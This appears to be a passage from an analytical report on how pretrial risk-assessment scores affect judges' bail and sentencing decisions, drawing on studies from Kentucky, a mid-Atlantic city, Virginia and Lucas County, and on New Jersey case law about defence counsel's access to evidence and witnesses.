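The first comparison was between risk groups. High-risk defendants got no recommendation, so a change in their treatment would have suggested another cause, but their treatment stayed the same. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from a starting rate of 31 percent, an increase of about half.

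The second comparison used the cutoff between "moderate" and "high" risk. Defendants with 13 and 14 points have nearly the same record and predicted risk, but the judge hears only that one is "moderate" and the other is "high." If the chance of release changes smoothly with each added point but drops suddenly between 13 and 14, the label is the likely cause. This method, called regression discontinuity, works as long as nothing else that affects release changes abruptly at the cutoff.

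In Kentucky, two things besides the label changed at the cutoff. From June 2011, the recommendation stopped at 14. The share of defendants with a prior felony conviction also rose, from around 40 percent just below the cutoff to around 60 percent just above it, because of how the checklist awarded points. Albright therefore measured the drop both before and after the law. The label and the difference in felony convictions were present both times, so subtracting the first drop from the second should isolate the effect of the recommendation.

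A second cutoff, between 5 and 6 points, provided a check. The label changed there from "low" to "moderate", but the law recommended release for both.

| Cutoff | What differs across it | Gap in release without money bail, before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low / moderate (5 or 6 points) | Label | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points (not significant) |
| Moderate / high (13 or 14 points) | Label and felony record, plus the recommendation after the law | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |

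The recommendation raised the rate of release without money bail by about 6.2 percentage points for people near the upper cutoff. That is an increase of nearly 40 percent, because 16 percent of defendants with 14 points were released without money bail.

At the lower cutoff, a "low" label instead of a "moderate" one gave defendants an advantage of almost 10 percentage points after the law, although the official advice was the same for both labels and the defendants' records hardly differed. A judge who had asked about the record would have had little reason to treat them so differently.

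Before the law, some judges may never have heard the risk level, so the new duty to report it could account for part of the 6.2 points. The gap at the lower cutoff was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after. If the label has the same effect whenever a judge hears it, judges heard it in about 80 percent of cases before the law (7.9 divided by 9.9). The label's full effect at the upper cutoff could then have been at most 8.1 points (6.5 divided by 0.8), and reporting it in the remaining 20 percent of cases would add at most 1.6 points. Subtracting up to 1.6 points leaves a recommendation effect of between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40 percent.

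The study is careful but covers a short period. The checklist had been in use for less than three months when the law took effect, so the figures from before the law are much noisier than the later ones. The study also ends in June 2013, and its estimate is an average over two years, so it is compatible with Stevenson's finding that the law's effects wore off.

### Making a mistake cheaper

Why would a recommendation matter to a judge who already knows the risk level? Albright's answer is blame. A simplified version of the model says that the judge requires money bail if

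*r* × *B* > *d* × *J*

where *r* is the chance that the defendant will miss court or be arrested if released without money bail, *B* is the blame the judge expects if that happens, *d* is the chance that money bail would keep the defendant in jail, and *J* is what jailing someone costs the judge.

Suppose *r* is 15 percent, *B* is 100, *d* is 50 percent and *J* is 20. The expected blame for release is 15 and the corresponding figure for money bail is 10, so the judge sets money bail. Now suppose the legislature recommends release. The judge can point to the law if the defendant is later arrested, so *B* falls to 60. The expected blame for release drops to 9, and the judge releases the defendant, although nothing about the defendant has changed.

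If the recommendation worked only by informing judges about risk, it should have had no effect on judges who already had the risk level. Albright also looked at people charged with misdemeanors who scored zero, with no convictions, pending cases or missed court dates. Judges had little to learn about this group, and before the law they released 66 percent of them without money bail. The recommendation raised that share by about 15 percentage points.

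This is good evidence that recommendations do more than convey information, but weaker evidence that judges follow them to avoid blame. Some judges may have thought they ought to do what the legislature recommended, and others may not have wanted to explain an override, even in two words. Kentucky's district judges face elections, so one test would be whether the recommendation had more effect as an election approached.

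The finding supports part of the critics' argument, that judges treat official advice as protection from blame. But in Kentucky this encouraged release, because the law never recommended detention. Albright expects harsh recommendations to push judges the other way. After a man released on low bail in Milwaukee killed people in 2021, part of the criticism was that the bail had been out of line with his risk assessment. A judge who remembers that case has a reason to follow a harsh recommendation, but Kentucky's data can't show how strong that reason is.

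The records also show the score and the decision, but not what the officer and the judge discussed by phone. Albright assumes that calls were short for people with clean records and longer for people with longer criminal records, because there was more to discuss. If so, calls varied in length for reasons unrelated to the recommendation.

### Overrides in a mid-Atlantic city

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) provides some evidence from a court where the risk tool can recommend detention. It examines 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large, unnamed mid-Atlantic city from October 2016 to March 2020. The city's own tool gives separate scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missed court dates and the risk of new arrests. It recommends detention when the new-arrest score is 6, as it was in about 16 percent of cases.

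The recommendation seems to affect judges' decisions. Release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points where the advice changed from release to detention. The score on the sheet also changes from 5 to 6 at that point, so the drop may reflect the number as well as the advice. Judges still went against 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain.

Judges in this court generally decided bail before the hearing, based on a written report, without having spoken to the defendant or either lawyer. They then announced the decision at a hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes, with the defendant on a video link from the jail. Judges typically asked the defendant no questions. Prosecutors almost never attended, and public defenders said little.

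In one court, judges rejected more than half of the tool's recommendations to detain and still decided before the hearing began. An override rate therefore doesn't show whether anyone heard evidence. It is also unclear whether the score led judges to decide before hearings, because the city had used risk scores since the mid-2000s and Angelova and colleagues have no record of how judges worked before that.

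The written report also contained much more than a score. In one example, the defendant scored 4 for new arrests and 5 for missed court dates, and the tool recommended release with regular reporting. The same report showed that he was homeless and charged with endangering children. A pretrial officer had recommended overriding the tool, noting signs of mental illness, a possible threat to others and an earlier release on similar charges. A judge who read the report had used some evidence about the individual, although nobody had tested it.

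### Judges against the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues tested whether overrides made decisions more accurate by comparing each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they compared the results with what would have happened if the court had released the 80 with the lowest scores. Comparing judges only by the misconduct rate among the defendants they released would be unfair, because a judge who releases more people takes on riskier defendants.

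Some of those 80 would be people the judge had jailed, which raises the same selective labels problem as in Dane County. The researchers solved it with the court's rota. A defendant's judge depended largely on the shift, so different judges saw similar people. Some judges released nearly everyone with low scores, so their results show roughly how the whole low-scoring group behaves. Where no judge released everyone, the researchers drew a line through the judges' results and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent.

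The researchers estimate that 90 percent of judges did worse than the tool. On average, overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested by 2.4 percentage points. About 69 percent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though the data are consistent with anything from about 41 to 97 percent. The 90 percent estimate is more certain, and it held up when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests, or only new arrests for violent crimes.

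This appears to conflict with the Dane County finding that the tool's recommendations led to more needless cash bonds than the commissioner's decisions did, but the two studies measure different things. The mid-Atlantic comparison fixes the number of people released, so it tests only whether the tool or the human decision-makers rank defendants better. The Dane County comparison also reflects the thresholds local officials set for the tool's recommendations, so a harsh matrix makes the tool's results look worse.

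### What the better judges used

The remaining 10 percent of judges outperformed the tool. They overrode it about as often as the other judges did and did not stand out in experience, party or legal training. Police work was the only background that predicted performance, and former officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Because the data were too noisy to rate each judge reliably, that group includes every judge who had at least a modest chance of being better than the tool.

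Both groups treated the facts in the score in nearly the same way. They parted company over facts that the tool ignored:

- The weaker judges were more likely to jail people who had no telephone or lived out of state, which did little to predict trouble.
- The better judges were more cautious about people accused of violence against an adult, or whose report noted an aggravating factor, and both of these did predict trouble.
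- The weaker judges set money bail more often. The better ones more often ordered drug treatment, supervision or no contact with a victim.

In a survey of 28 of the judges about when they set money bail, the better group reported paying more attention to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford. The weaker group reported giving more weight to demographic facts, mainly race. The survey is small, but the answers fit the court records.

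These findings partly support the case for fuller hearings. In ten minutes, a defence lawyer could tell the judge something useful about a defendant's mental health, drug use or money that a judge who relied only on the score would miss. But most judges made worse decisions when they went beyond the score, so more information alone might not help. The better judges also worked mostly from the written report, before anyone had spoken.

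Some judges who overrode the tool were also taking a shortcut, because they weren't weighing evidence about the defendant. The researchers found that after judges handled the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime while awaiting trial, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts. The weaker judges accounted for the drop, and it mostly affected non-white defendants, whose release rate fell by 10 percentage points. Most of the extra detentions went against a recommendation to release.

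### Overriding in one direction

Judges in the mid-Atlantic city mostly overrode advice to detain, but Human Rights Watch found that judges in California overrode advice to release far more often than advice to detain. The California pattern doesn't establish that judges were deferring to harsh recommendations, because a harsh judge who never looks at the recommendations can produce the same pattern.

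If a judge ignores the sheet and jails 70 percent of defendants whatever it recommends, she will override 70 percent of the recommendations to release and only 30 percent of the recommendations to detain. She will seem to defer to the sheet when it recommends detention, although it has had no effect on her decisions.

The same calculation works for the mid-Atlantic city, where 83 percent of defendants got out before trial.

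| | Advice to release overridden | Advice to detain overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Judge who ignores the sheet and jails 70% | 70% | 30% |
| Judge who ignores the sheet and releases 83% | 17% | 83% |
| Actual decisions in the mid-Atlantic city | 12% | 54% |
| Judge who always follows the sheet | 0% | 0% |

The real decisions fall between those of a hypothetical judge who ignores the sheet and one who always follows it. This would be consistent with some influence, but independent judges would also produce this pattern if they read the same criminal record as the tool and drew similar conclusions. The drop of nearly 14 points at the cutoff is better evidence of influence than either override rate.

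Overrides are hard to identify in this data because Angelova and colleagues counted people as detained if they could not pay their bail and as released if they could. A judge who set a modest bail, expecting the defendant to pay it, may appear to have overridden advice to release if the defendant could not. If a wealthy relative paid a high bail, the judge who set it may appear to have overridden advice to detain.

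The California finding rules out simple deference, because a judge who deferred would follow the sheet on both release and detention. It doesn't show whether the sheet made detention easier. A judge might have jailed the same people without the sheet, or might have hesitated over some of them until they could cite it as a reason.

### Recommendations that mostly repeat the charge

Agreement between judges and recommendations is even weaker evidence of influence when the recommendation depends on the charge. Lowder and colleagues found that decision matrices can give charges more weight than risk, and Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges tend to do the same on their own. Such judges' decisions will therefore match the recommendations of a charge-based matrix even before the matrix has influenced them.

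A judge's rate of agreement with a county's matrix can fall even if she decides every case the same way as before. For example, a judge might jail everyone with a serious charge, which is 30 of every 100 defendants, and release the rest. If the matrix recommends detention for the same serious charges, she agrees with it every time. If the county then changes to a matrix based on scores, which recommends detention for 10 people, only 3 of whom have serious charges, she disagrees with it about 27 people she jails and 7 she releases. Her agreement falls from 100 percent to 66 percent.

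The Kentucky and mid-Atlantic studies are more useful than most in this respect, because in both places the recommendation followed from the score. Kentucky's checklist gave points for a serious felony charge, but no charge could determine the recommendation on its own. In New Jersey, a first-degree robbery charge led to a "no release" recommendation whatever the score, so a judge who followed it was not following a prediction.

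### Virginia's sentencing tool

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) discussed Kentucky and Virginia together in a brief on how a tool's effects depend on the way judges use it. Their full Virginia study, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), concerns sentencing, not bail. The defendants had already been convicted of felonies, and a judge at sentencing may properly consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk. In 2003, Virginia began giving judges a risk score that could be used to recommend an alternative to prison for people unlikely to reoffend.

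The scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter sentences to people with lower ones, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges departed from the tool's advice in consistent ways. For example, they were more lenient with young defendants, although young people reoffend more. Departures also tended to mean longer sentences for Black defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the study's simulation suggests fewer people would have gone to prison if judges had always followed the tool's advice, but reoffending would have been slightly higher.

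Risk scores had less influence on judges over time in both Virginia and Kentucky. The Virginia finding does not apply directly to bail hearings, because sentencing judges usually have more time and a fuller file. But if judges came to depend on scores as they got used to them, the data from these two states should have shown it.

### Does the 2026 review settle it?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review much of this research and conclude that risk scores have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They cite the high override rates, the scores' declining influence in Virginia, and the null result in Dane County. They think these findings should calm fears of automation bias among lawyers.

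The first half of that conclusion, that the effect is small, is a little too simple. One of the reviews they rely on, by Viljoen and colleagues (2019), combined 22 studies and found that the odds of being locked up were 37 percent lower with a risk tool. In a court that had been jailing 40 of every 100 people, that would mean jailing about 30, which is a fairly large drop. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, which makes the estimate unreliable but doesn't show that the effect is small.

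Their list of references also omits both Stevenson's Kentucky study and Albright's, though they say their search was not exhaustive. Stevenson's results would have supported their conclusion. Albright's would have been harder to reconcile with it, since a 30 to 40 percent increase in lenient decisions is hard to call modest, even if it applies to people near a cutoff and may have faded. "Modest" still seems a fair word for the lasting effect on who is in jail, but too weak for the effect a new recommendation can have in its first two years.

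Frequent overrides are strong evidence that judges don't simply do whatever the score sheet recommends, but judges could override scores often and still skip hearings, as critics claim. A judge who glances at the score and the charge, then goes with the charge, can override the score without hearing a witness. Small average effects on decisions don't settle the question either, because a judge can hear less evidence and still reach the same decision.

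### Linking scores to court recordings

The bail studies above record scores, charges, decisions and what happened afterwards, but not how long anyone spoke or whether anyone testified. Some places have better information on hearings, but it can't be used to compare hearings before and after scores were introduced. New Jersey has counted thousands of detention hearings without publishing how long they lasted. Stemen and Griffin's observers in Illinois timed hearings and noted whether anyone called a witness, but Cook County's judges had scores throughout.

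Albright's method could be applied to hearings with little change. Many courts record their proceedings, so a researcher could measure how long each hearing lasted, match it to the defendant's risk score, and compare defendants just below a cutoff with those just above it. If hearings get shorter at the point where the sheet changes to "detain", and nothing else changes there, the sheet is the likely reason. In the mid-Atlantic city, about 6,000 people fell on the "detain" side in three and a half years, so there would be enough cases to study.

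In that city, though, timing the hearings would usually miss the decision, because the judges had made it before anyone appeared on screen. Researchers would need to time the judges' reading instead. Where judges work from electronic files, the court's computers may log when a judge opens the police affidavit and when he enters a decision. A judge who opens the affidavit for nearly everyone scored 5, but for hardly anyone scored 6, is using the score to decide how much evidence to look at, whatever he then orders.

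## What changes for defence counsel

Before risk scores, a defence lawyer at a bail hearing mainly had to answer the prosecutor. Now she may also have to answer a printed recommendation that the judge has already read. She still has to check her client's record, explain the bad parts, tell the judge about his life and sometimes ask for a witness. A score makes some of these tasks easier and others harder.

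### Checking the record behind the score

Software calculates PSA scores, so arithmetic mistakes should be rare, but mistakes in the underlying records are harder to prevent. If a judge dismissed a charge last year and the clerk never closed the file, the software may still count the charge as pending.

Suppose this happens to a 21-year-old arrested in New Jersey for stealing a car. He has one misdemeanor and one felony conviction, has served a month in jail, and missed one court date last year.

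| Factor in the new-arrest score | Points as printed | Points after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | 2 | 2 |
| Another charge pending | 3 | 0 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in past two years | 1 | 1 |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 7 |
| Score | 6 | 5 |
| Recommendation | No release | Release with supervision |

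The recommendation changes because the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) advises against release for anyone who scores 6 on either scale, unless the charge is too minor for detention. The lawyer can correct the mistake with the court's record of the dismissal.

An error of this kind can also change the recommendation without changing the score. The PSA counts pending charges as yes or no, so a second pending charge adds no points. But the DMF also recommends against release for people who already had charges pending from two separate arrests. If a defendant has one open case and an unclosed file makes it look like two, his scores stay the same but the recommendation becomes "no release", and a lawyer who rechecked only the points would miss the error.

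A defendant's score can also depend on how the court defines a pending charge. NACDL's *PSA Scoring Grids* counts a charge that was pending at the time of the alleged offence, while the guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research refers to the time of the arrest. Suppose police arrest a man for shoplifting in April, and then in May for a burglary he allegedly committed in March. The shoplifting charge was pending at the May arrest but not in March, so his new-arrest score differs by 3 points depending on which wording the court uses. The trial judge in *Mercedes* caught a similar mistake.

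### Explaining a factor and adding what it omits

A correct entry can still mislead. Human Rights Watch points out that the PSA counts a battery conviction for a push the same as one for a knife attack.

If a defence lawyer corrects an error in the score, the judge gets a new recommendation to follow. Explaining what her client did doesn't change the score, so she has to ask the judge to depart from the recommendation, which is probably harder to win. In New Jersey, a judge who releases someone against the recommendation has to say why.

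Defence counsel can also add facts that the PSA leaves out. New Jersey's bail law, quoted in the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Habeeb Robinson* (2017), lists eleven aspects of a defendant's history and character that a judge may weigh. The PSA covers two of them, criminal history and attendance at court. The prosecutor can add facts too. The website Mapping Pretrial Risk gives the example of an out-of-state warrant, which would probably count against the defendant.

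### Defenders who supported the tools

A low score gives the lawyer an official document that favours release. In December 2016, just before New Jersey's new system began, the ACLU of New Jersey, NACDL and the New Jersey Office of the Public Defender published *The New Jersey Pretrial Justice Manual* for defence lawyers. It advised lawyers to argue that the score was right if it was low or moderate, and to look for explanations behind the factors that raised it if it was high.

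The manual argued that replacing "gut instinct" with objective risk assessments could make bail decisions safer, fairer and more efficient, and cited Kentucky as a place where fewer people were in jail awaiting trial. Stevenson's later study weakened that part of the case by finding that the gains from Kentucky's 2011 law were small and wore off. The manual also acknowledged that defence lawyers disagreed about whether some of the factors disadvantaged minorities.

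The Public Defender and the ACLU, two of the three organisations, also objected to New Jersey's rule that a "no release" recommendation could be enough evidence for detention. These positions are consistent because a lawyer can accept the score as information and still deny that it proves anything about her client.

A public defender may find herself in the awkward position of relying on a low score for one client in the morning and asking the same judge to distrust another client's high score in the afternoon. Her best answer is that the law treats the two cases differently. Where the law presumes release, a low score supports the default, while a prosecutor who relies on a high score still has to meet a demanding standard of proof.

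### What prosecutors must disclose

To challenge the case for detention, the lawyer needs to see the evidence behind it. In *Robinson*, police had arrested a man over a fatal shooting on Christmas Day 2016, relying on two anonymous eyewitnesses. Prosecutors gave his lawyer the PSA report and some summary documents, but not the witness statements. The trial judge ordered prosecutors to hand over those statements, the photographs the witnesses had used to identify him, the police reports and a surveillance video.

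The New Jersey Supreme Court upheld the order except for the video, and rewrote the rule on disclosure. Prosecutors who seek detention must now provide:

- the complaint, the PSA report, the affidavit that sets out probable cause, and any preliminary police report
- statements and reports behind the affidavit, or behind any other evidence of the crime that they rely on
- statements and reports about flight, danger or obstruction of justice that they rely on
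- all evidence that tends to clear the defendant

The majority excluded most recordings from required disclosure because of the short deadlines. In another case, a judge had ordered prosecutors to disclose footage from 25 police body cameras before a detention hearing. Justice Albin, dissenting in part, objected that prosecutors could now give the defence a written summary of a video and withhold the video, even if it was their only evidence.

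The rule still requires much more disclosure than federal law, which has no disclosure provision for detention hearings. It also helps the defence examine the facts behind a score. If a prosecutor argues that missed court dates make someone a flight risk, the defence lawyer has good grounds to ask for the reports about them. Robinson had missed three, all in 2004 and 2005. The PSA gives a point for a date missed more than two years ago, however old it is, so the lawyer has to tell the judge that these were more than a decade old.

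Nothing on the court's list covers the tool's weights or the data that its developers used to test it.

### Questioning an officer and questioning a formula

Since *Ingram*, New Jersey prosecutors have not had to call a witness unless the judge requires one, so a defence lawyer who wants to question a police officer usually has to summon the officer herself. In *State v. Leo C. Pinkston* (2018), the New Jersey Supreme Court decided when defence lawyers may do this.

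Police tried to stop Leo Pinkston's car because it resembled one used in a shooting. He drove off and hit another car, and both caught fire. Prosecutors charged him with eluding the police and with assault. His risk scores were 2 for failure to appear and 4 for new arrest, with a flag for violence, and Pretrial Services recommended against release. But according to the police reports, the car had at first moved off slowly, the lighting was poor, and three officers had fired their guns. His lawyer wanted the officers to testify, arguing that Pinkston had not knowingly sped away from them and had crashed because they were shooting at him. The trial judge refused the request and ordered him detained.

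The Supreme Court held that defendants have only a qualified right to call hostile witnesses. The lawyer must explain what the testimony would probably add. If she is disputing probable cause, the testimony must tend to show that there was none. If she is disputing the need for detention, it must tend to undermine the prosecution's evidence "in a material way". If a police report already describes what the witness would say, she must also explain why the judge needs to hear the witness in person. The judge can refuse to allow the testimony even if she meets these requirements.

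The Supreme Court worried that an unlimited right to call witnesses would let a man accused of rape force the victim to testify within days of the arrest. That concern is serious, but it applies less when the witness is a police officer. The appeals court had adopted a similar test a few months earlier in *State v. Stewart* (summarised by New Jersey Courts), after a trial judge let a defendant subpoena officers who had been at the scene. Pinkston had pleaded guilty before the Supreme Court heard his case, so it did not decide whether his lawyer's request was good enough.

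The test requires the lawyer to predict a hostile witness's answers before she has asked him anything. Usually she can do that only from the police reports, as Pinkston's lawyer did, so her chance of being allowed to call a witness depends heavily on the disclosure that *Robinson* requires.

A lawyer can't cross-examine a score, even if she gets every witness she asks for. She can ask an officer how far away he was, how dark it was, and why his first report left out the gunfire. These questions test what he saw, how well he remembers it and whether he is telling the truth. They don't apply to a formula, which has no perception or memory of the events and always produces the same score from the same record.

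Defence counsel could question the pretrial officer who prepared the report, and he might admit that he never checked whether a charge was still open. He probably couldn't explain why a pending charge is worth 3 points instead of 2. A statistician who helped build the tool could, but the answer would be about the tool in general. Under *Pinkston*, counsel would have to show that this answer undermined the case for detaining the client, which would be difficult if the prosecutor was also relying on the charge and the criminal record.

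### Secret formulas and published ones

The PSA's factors and points are public, but some tools are trade secrets. The best known of these is COMPAS, a commercial tool. The National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies' *Pretrial Assessments* quotes researchers who say that the company behind COMPAS refuses to share the tool's factors, weights and detailed validation results. A lawyer who can't see the formula can't tell whether a mistake in the record changed the score. The association recommends transparent, non-profit, locally tested tools.

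Human Rights Watch thinks due process requires more than a published table of points. It wants defendants to be able to see the underlying data and the choices developers made in building the tool, and it notes criticism of the PSA's developer for not explaining enough of this.

| What the defence can see | What a lawyer can do with it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Factors and weights | Recalculate the score, find wrong inputs, and object when a prosecutor counts the same record twice | Whether the weights suit this county |
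| Validation data | Compare predicted and actual results, and look for groups whose risk the score misjudges | Whether this client will come back to court |
| The local decision matrix | Show that a recommendation came from the charge and not the scores | How much risk justifies jail |

A validation study in Lucas County, Ohio, found that among people with high scores for failure to appear, women were more likely than men to miss court. A lawyer for a high-scoring man could therefore argue that the score somewhat overstates his risk, but her argument would still rest on a group average rather than on evidence about him in particular.

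Most lawyers also couldn't do this analysis in the few days before a detention hearing. A public defender's office could pay an expert to do it once and give the results to all its lawyers, so disclosure helps a large office more than a lawyer working alone.

### What a lawyer at first appearance adds

The harm to a defendant from a shortened hearing depends partly on what his lawyer would have achieved in a full one. Some evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, where defendants used to get no free lawyer at their first appearance and even those who could pay for one rarely had one with them. The county's own analysis, *Public Defense at Preliminary Arraignments Associated with Reduced Jail Bookings* (2020), linked the presence of public defenders to fewer people going to jail and to smaller disparities.

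The county had adopted a pretrial risk tool by 2007. If judges were still using one when the defenders arrived, the lawyers apparently added something a score had not. The finding is only an association, though. If defenders worked mainly at times when police brought in less serious cases, fewer defendants would have gone to jail even without them.

A court could test whether risk scores replace part of the hearing by comparing how much having a lawyer changes release rates in cases with a score and in cases without one. The percentages below are invented.

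| | Released without a lawyer | Released with a lawyer | Difference the lawyer makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge has no score | 50% | 62% | 12 points |
| Judge has a score | 58% | 62% | 4 points |

In this court, the defence lawyer makes much less difference once the judge has a score. That might be harmless if her main contribution was to point out that her clients had clean records, since the judge can now learn that from the score. It would be more worrying if she also made less difference for clients whose best arguments are facts the PSA leaves out, such as a job or a place in drug treatment. That would suggest judges had stopped considering those facts.

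### When there are too few lawyers

A right to a hearing does little for a defendant who has no lawyer to prepare for it. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Joseph Walsh & another vs. Commonwealth* (2020) describes how prosecutors in Worcester County sought to jail Walsh and his co-defendant as dangerous in the autumn of 2018. No defence lawyer appeared on the day of the hearing, because one man had no lawyer and the other's had the wrong date. The two men waited in jail for another 11 days. When the hearing took place, the judge decided that conditions of release would keep the community safe, but he set bail at $7,500 and $5,000 to make sure the men came to court, and neither could pay.

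Hearings of this kind in the county's Superior Court rose from 54 in 2016 to 111 in 2018, and lawyers must prepare for them intensively at short notice. Of the 56 private lawyers qualified to take the court's cases for poor defendants, 20 took two or fewer in the second half of 2018. The evidence suggested that the reasons were overwork, low pay and better-paid work elsewhere.

The two men asked the state's highest court to require a full evidentiary hearing, with clear and convincing proof, before a judge could hold someone on bail he can't afford. The court refused, calling this impractical because judges had to hold many bail hearings quickly and with limited evidence. This supports the critics' view that a shortage of time leads courts to limit hearings. But the court did not rely on a risk score to justify the limit, so courts can limit hearings without one.

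A shortage of lawyers could also make a score more influential, because a county can print a PSA report for every defendant even when it can't find a lawyer for each. Some of the judges Esthappan interviewed worked in courts where defendants had no lawyer to supply the missing facts. In such a court, the report may be the fullest account of the defendant that the judge has, and nobody is there to point out that a charge listed as pending no longer exists.

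### Guilty pleas in Lucas County

A guilty plea at the first appearance removes the need for a detention hearing, usually before the defence has seen much of the evidence. Human Rights Watch reported in its 2018 Q&A that after Lucas County began using the PSA in January 2015, the share of people pleading guilty at their first appearance doubled and more people were jailed before trial.

The claim goes back to a presentation by Marie VanNostrand, a researcher who worked with the county on its reforms. According to the presentation, the share of defendants who pleaded guilty at first appearance rose from 8 percent before the PSA to 16.1 percent afterwards. *New Data* (2016), published by the PSA's developer, Arnold Ventures, reported that the share of cases "resolved" at first appearance rose from 8 to 17 percent, and presented this as a sign that the courts were working more efficiently. Because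 the two sets of figures are so close, most of the resolved cases were probably guilty pleas.

The evidence is weak, however. The presentation compared one year under the PSA with the previous three years combined, so it can't show whether pleas were already rising. A note on Arnold Ventures' *New Data From Ohio Validates PSA Impact* later warned that the conclusions relied on research results that "could not be reproduced", though it does not mention pleas specifically. A new analysis of jail bookings from 2012 to 2018 found that the release rate fell from 86 to 80 percent after the PSA was introduced, but its summary gives no figures for guilty pleas.

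Much else changed at about the same time. In 2015, the county also introduced pretrial supervision and a new policy for releases under a federal court order (Lucas County, 2025). According to the Safety and Justice Challenge (2026), a programme that helps counties reduce their jail populations, the county's reforms also included diversion, alternatives to detention and more treatment. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Lucas County Reducing Reliance on Jail* also lists changes in policing, releases at booking and a weekly review of people in jail, meant to move their cases along.

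The drop in emergency releases under the court order may matter most. The order capped the jail at 403 inmates, and before 2015 the county often made room by releasing people based on their charge. Arnold Ventures reported that these releases fell from 39 percent of defendants to 5 percent. Defendants who expect to be released because the jail is full have less reason to plead guilty.

A rough calculation shows how much of the rise in guilty pleas the drop in emergency releases could explain. Suppose all emergency releases happened before the first appearance, and nobody released this way pleaded guilty at that appearance. Under the old system, 61 of every 100 defendants would then have faced the judge without an emergency release, and 8 of those 61 (13 percent) pleaded guilty. Under the new system, 95 would have faced the judge, and 16 of them (17 percent) pleaded guilty. The rate would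 have risen by about a third instead of doubling. Some emergency releases actually came later, so this calculation probably overstates their effect.

The PSA was part of the policy that replaced emergency releases, so it may have contributed to the extra pleas. But it could have done so by changing who stayed in jail, not by leading judges to cut hearings short. The opposite happened in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that the reforms there left fewer defendants in jail and that fewer cases ended in guilty pleas. Both counties used the same tool, but in each, pleas rose or fell with the number of people held in jail.

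## The presumption of innocence and proof by statistics

The law presumes that everyone at a bail hearing is innocent, but American judges disagree about what the presumption does before trial. It may govern only proof at trial, where the prosecution must prove the charge beyond reasonable doubt and jurors may not hold the arrest against the defendant. Or it may also bar the state from treating someone as dangerous before he is convicted. A judge who jails a man because of his risk score probably violates the presumption on this broader reading, but on the narrower one he does not violate it, though he may be making a mistake.

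### Two readings in the Supreme Court

The main authority for the narrow reading is *Bell v. Wolfish* (1979). People awaiting trial in a federal jail in New York had challenged its conditions, including body searches after visits and the housing of two people in rooms built for one. The Supreme Court majority wrote that the presumption of innocence has "no application" to the rights of people held in jail before trial. Justice Stevens wrote in dissent that it "colors all of the government's actions toward persons not yet convicted".

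*Bell* was about how a jail may treat people, and the detainees accepted that the government could hold them, so it is weaker authority on who should be in jail. On that question, supporters of the broad reading can cite *Stack v. Boyle* (1951), in which the Supreme Court said that without a right to bail before trial, the presumption of innocence "would lose its meaning".

In *Stack*, a trial court had set bail at $50,000 each for twelve people charged under a law against advocating the overthrow of the government. The prosecution's only evidence that they might flee was that four other people, convicted under the same law in New York, had jumped bail. Nothing connected those four to the twelve. The Supreme Court held that bail must rest on standards relevant to the particular defendant. A risk score also predicts what one person will do from what others did, but it draws on hundreds of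 thousands of cases instead of four, and it uses the defendant's own record.

Taken strictly, the broad reading rules out any detention for dangerousness, however good the evidence. Justice Marshall took roughly that position in his *Salerno* dissent. New York comes closest to it in practice. According to the CUNY Institute for State and Local Governance's *The Dangers of Considering “Dangerousness”*, the state's 2019 bail law again left dangerousness out of the decision. About half of the states that do name dangerousness define it vaguely, with phrases such as "danger to the public". Judges may still consider danger even where the law leaves it out. Gouldin cites research by Baradaran and McIntyre which found that most state judges consider danger far more than flight, even though some states call flight the primary concern.

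### Baughman's limit on finding facts

Baughman (2023), in *Taming Dangerousness*, tries to give the broad reading a firmer legal basis. Courts have concentrated on danger for forty years, she argues, partly because nobody has spelled out the rights on the other side. She derives four protections from the constitutional rights to due process, equal protection, counsel and freedom from excessive bail:

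- a presumption that the accused goes home
- a real chance to prepare a defence
- a ban on judges finding facts about the crime before trial
- equal treatment of rich and poor

One of her examples is Bethany Edmond, a homeless woman arrested in Tennessee for three misdemeanors. She had 36 cents and no lawyer, and after a cursory hearing she went to jail because she could not pay a $1,500 bond.

The ban on finding facts matters most for risk scores. Baughman relies on the cases that began with *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000), which held that a jury must find any fact, other than a prior conviction, that raises a sentence above the legal maximum. If a judge can't add two years to a sentence by deciding that a crime was worse than the jury found, it seems odd that a judge can jail someone for months after deciding that he probably committed the crime he is charged with.

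Her view conflicts with existing law. The federal Bail Reform Act requires judges to consider the weight of the evidence against the defendant, as the 1966 Act did. *Salerno* treated detention for dangerousness as regulation, not punishment, so the *Apprendi* cases have little application to it. Illinois goes further and requires the prosecution to show that the defendant probably committed the crime.

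Some opponents of risk scores also disagree with her. Human Rights Watch wants prosecutors to show sufficient evidence of guilt before a judge can detain anyone, which requires the judge to weigh that evidence. This requirement protects a defendant when the case against him is weak, but when the case is strong, the judge comes close to convicting him before trial. A compromise would let weak evidence count in favour of release without letting strong evidence count as proof of danger.

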